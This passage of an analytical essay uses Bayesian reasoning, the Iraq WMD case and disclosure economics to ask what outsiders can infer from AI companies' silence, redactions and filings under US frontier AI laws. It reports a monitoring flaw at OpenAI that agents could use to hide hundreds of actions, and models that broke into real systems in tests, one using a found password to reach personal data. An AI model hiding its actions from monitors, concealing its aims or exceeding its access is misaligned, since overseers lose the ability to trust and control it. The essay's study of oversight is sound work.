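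These numbers look far more optimistic than the 15 per cent of chips that Epoch had located because they apply to a cooperative agreement, under which inspectors would have manufacturers' sales records and access to the sites. No such agreement exists now, so a foreign government has neither.

Hiding the 1.5 million chips would take 15 sites if each held 100,000, about the most that anyone might conceal in one place. If each site had a 10 per cent chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others, inspectors would have a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one. Splitting the chips among 150 sites of 10,000 would make each site harder to find, but if the chance per site fell only to 2 per cent, the chance of finding at least one would rise to 95 per cent. Dispersal helps the hider only when the risk at each site falls faster than the number of sites grows. These rates are invented,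 and the discoveries might not be independent, because one well-placed informant could expose every site at once.

The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 per cent chance that a covert project in its scenario would both stay hidden and move fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader on its blog objects that China might gain simply because the deal slowed America down, with the covert project as a bonus. This is a fair objection to the conclusion about motive, but it doesn't affect the probability estimate. The team says its members had differing intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

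### Iraq's missing weapons

In 2002 the United States and Britain had many of the sources of evidence these proposals call for, including satellites, informants, defectors and, from late November, inspectors on the ground, but they still wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

The United Nations Security Council had ordered Iraq to declare all its weapons programmes, and on 7 December 2002 Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages. Inspectors found that much of the material was old and did not fill known gaps. Iraq said, for example, that it had made 8,500 litres of anthrax before the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed all of it, but it had no convincing proof of the destruction. It had also hidden its biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995. American and British leaders took the gaps and the history of deceit as evidence that the weapons still existed.

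The reasoning was understandable, because a government with hidden weapons would almost certainly make an incomplete declaration, say 95 per cent of the time. The mistake was in estimating how often a government without weapons would do the same. Someone who assumes that a government with nothing to hide would make a full declaration might put the chance of an incomplete one at 10 per cent. That gives a likelihood ratio of 9.5, which takes an observer from even odds to about 90 per cent confidence that the government has hidden weapons.

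The findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which the American-led coalition sent to search the country after the invasion, show why the second figure should have been much higher. The group concluded in its September 2004 report that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible sign that production had resumed. Iraq had destroyed much of the stockpile in secret and kept poor records, so it couldn't prove what it had done. Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. Shortly before the war, he surprised some of his own generals by telling them there were none. If a government in that position would produce an incomplete declaration 70 per cent of the time, the ratio is only 1.4, and the observer's estimate rises from 50 per cent to 58.

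The inspections should have lowered the estimate. Between November 2002 and March 2003, the United Nations team visited more than 400 sites and found no evidence of revived programmes. If there was a 60 per cent chance that so many visits would have turned up something had the weapons existed, then finding nothing has a ratio of 0.4. That lowers the cautious observer's estimate from 58 per cent to 35, and the alarmed observer's from 90 to 79. Officials who answered that Iraq was good at hiding things were treating the ratio as 1, which would leave the estimate unchanged.

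The Butler Review, a British inquiry that reported in July 2004, expressed surprise that neither ministers nor intelligence agencies had formally reassessed their sources as inspectors kept finding little. It found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the government's published dossier had presented the intelligence as stronger than it was. It also found that analysts, having underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, risked overcorrecting. Later checks cast doubt on a high proportion of Britain's human sources. The best-known bad source was one of Germany's, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball. The United States repeated his claims about mobile germ laboratories in a speech to the Security Council, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made them up.

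The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, but it found no written plan for doing so. A search of the archives alone would have missed his intent. The group relied largely on interviews with him and with captured officials, who said they had understood his wishes without formal orders.

An AI agreement would probably run into the anthrax problem in its first month. If Epoch's median estimate is right, Chinese companies hold hundreds of thousands of smuggled H100-equivalents, which they have good reason to leave off a declaration whether or not the state has a secret programme. American inspectors who compared the declaration with manufacturers' records would find an alarming gap, but it would be weak evidence of a secret programme. An amnesty for smuggled chips, announced before the declarations were due, would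 give owners who weren't part of a secret programme less reason to hide them. If the amnesty cut the chance of a gap from 70 per cent to 20 per cent for a state without a secret programme, and the chance for a state with one stayed at 95 per cent, the likelihood ratio of a gap would rise from 1.4 to almost 5.

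## What do silence, redaction and disclosure rules tell an outsider?

Iraq's incomplete declaration was weak evidence of hidden weapons because a government with no such weapons could easily have left the same gaps. Similarly, when an AI company publishes nothing about its crisis exercises or its plans for a new law, an outsider can't interpret the silence without knowing how often a company with nothing to hide would also keep quiet.

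### Five firms with grades

Economists began with an argument that silence should hardly ever occur. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of it in 1981. Suppose an inspector has privately graded five AI firms for safety, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each firm wants to seem as safe as possible to outsiders, and it can publish its grade or keep quiet, but can't fake it. Outsiders know that each firm got a different grade, and they assume that a silent firm has the average grade of all the silent ones.

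| Round | Grades of the silent firms | Their average | Who does better by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The two best firms publish because outsiders would otherwise assume they were 3s. Once they publish, outsiders assume the remaining firms are 2s, so the firm with a 3 publishes too, and then the firm with a 2. Only the worst firm stays silent, and everyone can work out its grade anyway. Economists call this unravelling.

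The process stops early if publishing harms the firm. Robert Verrecchia showed this in 1983, with the example of information that rivals could use. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 1.25 grades. The firm with a 5 still publishes, since 3.75 is better than the average of 3. The average of the remaining firms is then 2.5, so the firm with a 4 publishes too, since it keeps 2.75. But the firm with a 3 would be left with 1.75 if it published, and outsiders will assume it has a 2 if it doesn't. It stays silent, so outsiders can conclude only that a silent firm has a 3 or less. If the harm is greater than two grades, no firm publishes, and outsiders learn nothing from silence.

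Another obstacle, which Ronald Dye found in 1985, is that a firm may have nothing to publish. Suppose the inspector has visited only five of ten firms, which again have the grades 1 to 5. The other five are ungraded but just as safe on average. If outsiders can't tell which firms the inspector visited, the firms with a 1 and a 2 can keep quiet and be taken for ungraded firms. These seven firms average about 2.6, so both low-graded firms do better than if they published their grades. An AI company that has never held a crisis exercise is like an ungraded firm, and outsiders can't tell its silence from that of a company whose exercise went badly.

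Hidden plans pose a further difficulty that grades don't, because a company can publish its relocation file but can't prove that there isn't another one. A company with a secret plan can also say "We have no secret plan," so an honest company has no easy way to set itself apart.

Outsiders also have to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or showed nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, only senders with a 1 should have kept quiet, but senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they couldn't see.

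The senders had judged the receivers accurately, on average, so staying silent made sense. If receivers respond to silence by guessing 2, a sender with a 1 gains a point by saying nothing. The receivers' mistake resembles the one people made with the urns, when they gave too little weight to how a sender had chosen the ball. Jin and colleagues found this mistake when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Readers of AI companies' reports rarely get any, because nobody tells them afterwards what a silent company was holding back. According to a column on VoxEU, an economics site, policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

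### What silence is worth

Suppose again that one AI company in ten has a hidden plan, and that those companies never publish their planning files. Out of 1,000 companies, 100 have a hidden plan and stay silent. If 30 per cent of the other 900 publish their files, 630 stay silent, so 100 of the 730 silent companies have a hidden plan, or 14 per cent. If 95 per cent of the 900 publish, only 45 stay silent, so 100 of the 145 silent companies have a hidden plan, or 69 per cent.

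| Share of companies without a plan that publish | Probability of a plan if a company is silent |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 95% | 69% |
| 99% | 92% |

The silent company does the same thing in every row, and only the other companies' behaviour differs. How much companies normally disclose depends on the subject. Large AI companies generally publish a safety policy, so one that didn't would stand out. Hardly any publish their crisis exercises, so Anthropic's refusal to comment on Curi's story should barely change a reader's estimate.

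The table also assumes that no company with a plan would publish anything. If half of them released harmless-looking files, then in the row for 95 per cent, the chance that a silent company had a plan would fall from 69 to 53 per cent. Publishing would no longer rule out a plan, since about one publisher in 18 would have one.

Some organisations deliberately make their silence uninformative. American intelligence agencies often refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, a practice named after the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The refusal protects a secret only if the agency gives the same answer when there is no record. If a company promptly denies most false stories but declines to comment on another story, reporters have reason to suspect that it may be true.

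### Five sets of rules

A law can, within months, raise the share of companies that publish. Three American states now have such laws for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as following the same template. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means practically every major developer in the world.

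The main document is a frontier AI framework, in which a company explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois version must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous and how the company protects unreleased models from theft. The summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists risks from a company's internal use of its own models. Companies must also publish a shorter transparency report when they release a new model.

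The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary.

| Rules | What companies must publish | What they may withhold | Exercises and contingency plans |
|---|---|---|---|
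| California, SB 53 | A framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Only an account of how the company handles critical safety incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same | Largely the same | Largely the same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, plus a summary and a redacted copy of a yearly audit | The same grounds, for the audit too | An auditor can see them if the audit requires it |
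| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive business information | Not by name, though companies must have a process for serious incidents |
| White House Accord | Nothing | Everything | Companies decide for themselves |

None of these rules would make an AI company publish the relocation file. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Neither a move to Norway nor a plan to lobby Congress after a disaster fits that definition. A company that rehearsed its response to an escape by its own agents would have to describe its general procedure for such incidents, but not the rehearsal or its results. The laws have therefore made it suspicious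 for a large developer to have no framework, but outsiders can infer only about as much as before from silence on anything else.

The permitted grounds for redaction are broad. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Illinois law leaves developers some discretion over what they need to redact. California asks a company to describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the unredacted original for five years. A reader learns more from a passage labelled "monitoring failures, removed for security" than from an unexplained redaction.

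Illinois goes furthest towards letting somebody check what companies redact. From 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, auditors must get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. State officials may not get much more than the public does. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* and DLA Piper both say the attorney general gets the redacted report, while Cooley (2026) mentions only "the audit report". The state's own reports on the law must also leave out trade secrets and security details, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

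*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the law but calls its audit requirement relatively modest, because the auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. Akerman, another law firm, compares this to securities law, under which the state makes companies disclose and leaves the public to judge. A company that wants an easy audit can write a vague framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint of this kind from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin says Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its own safety policy and doesn't bind the company at all on internal use of its models. Dario Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

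Illinois requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the change within 30 days, with a justification. This requirement may reveal more than the audit, because over several years it will produce a dated record of every promise the company has weakened. An outsider could compare those dates with product launches, much as Judge Lin compared the dates of the Pentagon's memos with those of Anthropic's public statements.

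Penalties affect how far readers can trust what companies publish. Illinois can fine companies for misleading statements, according to McDermott. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue. A fine that small wouldn't deter a company with a valuable secret, though the embarrassment of being fined might.

The White House Accord calls for four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The auditor's findings go to that committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a promise that the steps will give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", but none of the steps gives the public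 a document. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Outsiders can at least ask each company to name its auditor.

### What lay under the redactions

Readers seldom learn what a company has redacted, but in October 2026 they learned something about one case. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, had read the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the risks from Anthropic's own models. The public version omits some passages and includes a section on the scope of the redactions.

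In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause one. They thought Anthropic's report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (the possibility that a model has aims its makers didn't intend). They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

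A reader who saw only the public version and assumed the missing passages were like the rest would therefore have been too optimistic. This doesn't show that Anthropic cut the examples to look better. Examples of what monitoring missed would help an attacker, and future models could learn from them, since companies train models on public text. Even a company with excellent monitoring would have reason to cut examples of its few failures.

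Suppose that 30 per cent of AI companies have weak monitoring, and that 80 per cent of those companies redact examples of failure, while 40 per cent of the other companies do. A reader who sees the redaction should then raise the probability of weak monitoring from 30 to 46 per cent. A reviewer who reads the examples can revise that probability much more.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. If companies vetoed every critical review, the favourable ones that remained would be very weak evidence, just as three reported heads are weak evidence from someone who never reports tails. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic cut nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic let a critical review through, which is some evidence that it doesn't use its veto to block criticism, though readers can't count reviews that never appeared.

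METR published a second assessment on 5 November, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time it had about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

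Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

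His argument is good for the causes of the speed-up but weaker for its size, because knowing the size wouldn't give rivals a technique to copy, though they might hurry if the number were large enough. Anthropic also let METR see the data. A company that had decided to conceal its pace would be unlikely to invite researchers in for 11 weeks and then let them publish that its own report had understated that pace.

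The two reviews of Anthropic and a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026 had quite different terms. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the pilot, to which the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher.

| Review | What the reviewers saw | What the company could do | What the reviewers could tell readers |
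|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misalignment | The internal risk report | Veto the review or cut any of it | That Anthropic had cut nothing |
| Anthropic, speed of research | The internal report, company data and staff | Cut non-public information | Whether it had made cuts, and whether findings depended on them |
| OpenAI, monitoring | Code, documents and some technical staff | Cut sensitive information | A broad summary, without disclosing the cuts |

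The public received only a summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. The summary disclosed serious flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. But readers couldn't tell whether the summary included the report's worst finding.

A short statement about redactions requires almost nothing of a company and removes much of this uncertainty. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions beyond what the text notes. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report with access to five passages missing from the public version. Readers who trust METR can use a statement about redactions without seeing the redacted material. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but does accept free use of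 the companies' models.

### A prospectus that lists everything

A company's disclosures can also tell an outsider little because they list too many risks. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement that describes the main risks to investors. Investors can sue if the filing leaves out something important, but hardly anyone sues because it lists too many dangers, so lawyers include every danger they can think of.

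Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company warned that its models could undermine safety research, introduce flaws into its systems and hide their aims from the people testing them. thezvi wrote that the filing "repeats a lot".

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an AI company has weak monitoring. Suppose also that 99 per cent of companies with weak monitoring warn investors that their monitoring may fail, as do 95 per cent of those with good monitoring. A warning then raises the probability of weak monitoring only to 31 per cent. The absence of a warning is more informative. It lowers the probability to 8 per cent, because only 1 per cent of companies with weak monitoring leave the warning out, compared with 5 per cent of the others.

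Statements about what has already happened are better evidence than warnings, because a company would not report incidents it had not had. Anthropic also wrote that its monitoring did not cover every deployment, and that four of its models had broken into real systems during tests, in sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. One of the models had used a password it found to gain administrator access and reach somebody's personal information. However, Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins before, so attentive readers already knew about them.

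Courts have given companies' lawyers a reason to be careful about writing "may" when describing something that has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent, over a software flaw that had exposed users' data. Alphabet had kept telling investors that such a flaw could harm its business, without disclosing that it had already found one.

A prospectus can even be evidence about the relocation file. A decision to move a company's computing abroad would matter a great deal to investors, and the directors who sign the filing can be personally liable for important omissions. If four in five companies that had decided to move would disclose it in a prospectus, and this company's doesn't mention a move, the probability that it has decided to move falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. The inference covers only decisions made by the date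 of the filing. It doesn't cover contingency plans, which companies rarely disclose to investors and which lawyers would probably advise them not to disclose.

### If companies published their exercises

If the companies published their crisis exercises, outsiders could see whether players switched the model off or called a press officer. Competitors could learn from each other's failures without repeating them, and legislators would know which powers the companies expected to need from the government. If most companies published, outsiders could also begin to infer something from a company's silence.

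Disclosure creates security risks that vary with the detail published. A report on a rehearsed cyberattack may name the system that failed first. If METR and Redwood had published the monitoring flaw at OpenAI in full before the company fixed it, anyone building an agent to evade monitoring could have used it. A list of what the company changed afterwards carries much less risk.

A less obvious harm is that people may stop planning. On the earlier figures, 90 per cent of companies with a hidden plan and 60 per cent of those without one have a relocation file. Suppose lawmakers start to treat any such file as proof of disloyalty. Half of the companies that have a file and have decided to leave switch to planning by word of mouth, so the share of companies with a hidden plan that have a file falls to 45 per cent. Most companies that wrote files only as a precaution stop writing them, so the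 share among companies without a hidden plan falls to 15 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a file rises from 1.5 to 3, and the probability of a hidden plan, given a file, rises from 14 to 25 per cent.

The lawmakers would feel vindicated because the files they found would now be more incriminating. But 405 of the 1,000 companies would have given up a plan they might have needed, even though they did not intend to leave. Outsiders would also catch fewer of the companies that were leaving, because only 45 of them would have a file, down from 90. The loss would be far more serious if the plans were for containing a runaway model rather than moving abroad.

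Other fields have dealt with this by protecting people who prepare. Under American rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the owner was negligent, because otherwise owners might put off the repairs. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA. A pilot who reports promptly usually escapes a penalty for an unintentional violation, and safety researchers learn about errors that would otherwise go unreported.

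The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks operating in the United States to write a plan for their own collapse, with a public section and a confidential one. Depositors don't take such a plan as a sign that a bank intends to fail, because every large bank must have one whatever its intentions (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1). The public also learns about the plans' quality from regulators, who announced in April 2016 that those of five of the eight largest American banks were not credible.

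Lawmakers could require AI companies to plan for an escaped model or a forced shutdown on the same terms. Then nobody could hold having a plan against a company, and a regulator could reject a bad plan. This wouldn't work for a plan to relocate, since no legislature is likely to order companies to prepare to avoid its own laws.

### Auditors, delays, summaries and whistleblowers

If full publication is too dangerous and outsiders learn too little from silence, someone has to see part of the material or see it later. The four usual arrangements for such access fail in different ways.

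| Arrangement | What outsiders gain | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential auditor | The opinion of someone who has read the whole file | The company pays, and may choose, the auditor |
| Delayed release | The documents themselves | They may arrive after the decision they bear on |
| Summary | Something to read now | The company chooses what to include |
| Whistleblower channel | Facts that nobody wrote down | It needs a person who knows and is willing to talk |

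The value of a clean audit depends on what the auditor may examine. Suppose an auditor with full access would detect 60 per cent of hidden plans and wrongly flag 5 per cent of companies that have none. If the probability of a hidden plan was 10 per cent before the audit, a clean report lowers it to 4.5 per cent and a report that flags a plan raises it to 57 per cent. An Illinois auditor checks compliance with a safety framework, so would have little reason to open the relocation file. A clean report from that auditor leaves the probability of a hidden move at about 10 per cent, whatever it shows about safety. Companies also resist wider access, partly because they fear that an evaluator could pass their secrets to a rival, as Reuters reported in October.

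Delay answers McCandlish's argument better than it might seem to, because AI techniques spread quickly and a road map that is valuable in November may be common knowledge a year later. The release date has to be fixed in advance, or the company will release only the files that have aged well. The company could also publish a digital fingerprint of each file at the start. A computer calculates this short string of characters from the file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a word, but it reveals practically nothing about the contents. When the file came out, anyone could check that it was the original. A company might still fingerprint several versions and later release the most flattering, so it would have to register one per exercise with a regulator. A year's delay can also be too long for political plans, since a file on how a company meant to influence a bill is of mostly historical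 interest once the bill has passed.

Summaries are weak evidence because the company chooses what to summarise, but random selection can remove some of this bias. Suppose a company holds 20 exercises a year and an auditor picks five at random for the company to summarise. If four of the 20 contain something troubling, the auditor has a 72 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is 25 per cent. The company could still write a bland summary, so the auditor would have to read the original and confirm that the summary is fair.

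The absence of whistleblower reports is evidence against a hidden plan. If 20 people would know of such a plan, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a year without a report lowers the probability of a plan from 10 per cent to just under 4. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance of reporting to 0.5 per cent, a year without a report lowers it only to about 9. Better protection for whistleblowers therefore makes the absence of reports stronger evidence, as well as making reports more likely.

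California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini, and Davis Wright Tremaine says Illinois adds stronger internal reporting channels. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, so an employee who knows of an unreported incident can identify a violation. But California's protection covers staff who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. It doesn't cover the accountant who paid the deposit on the foreign data centre, who would know more about the move than any of them.
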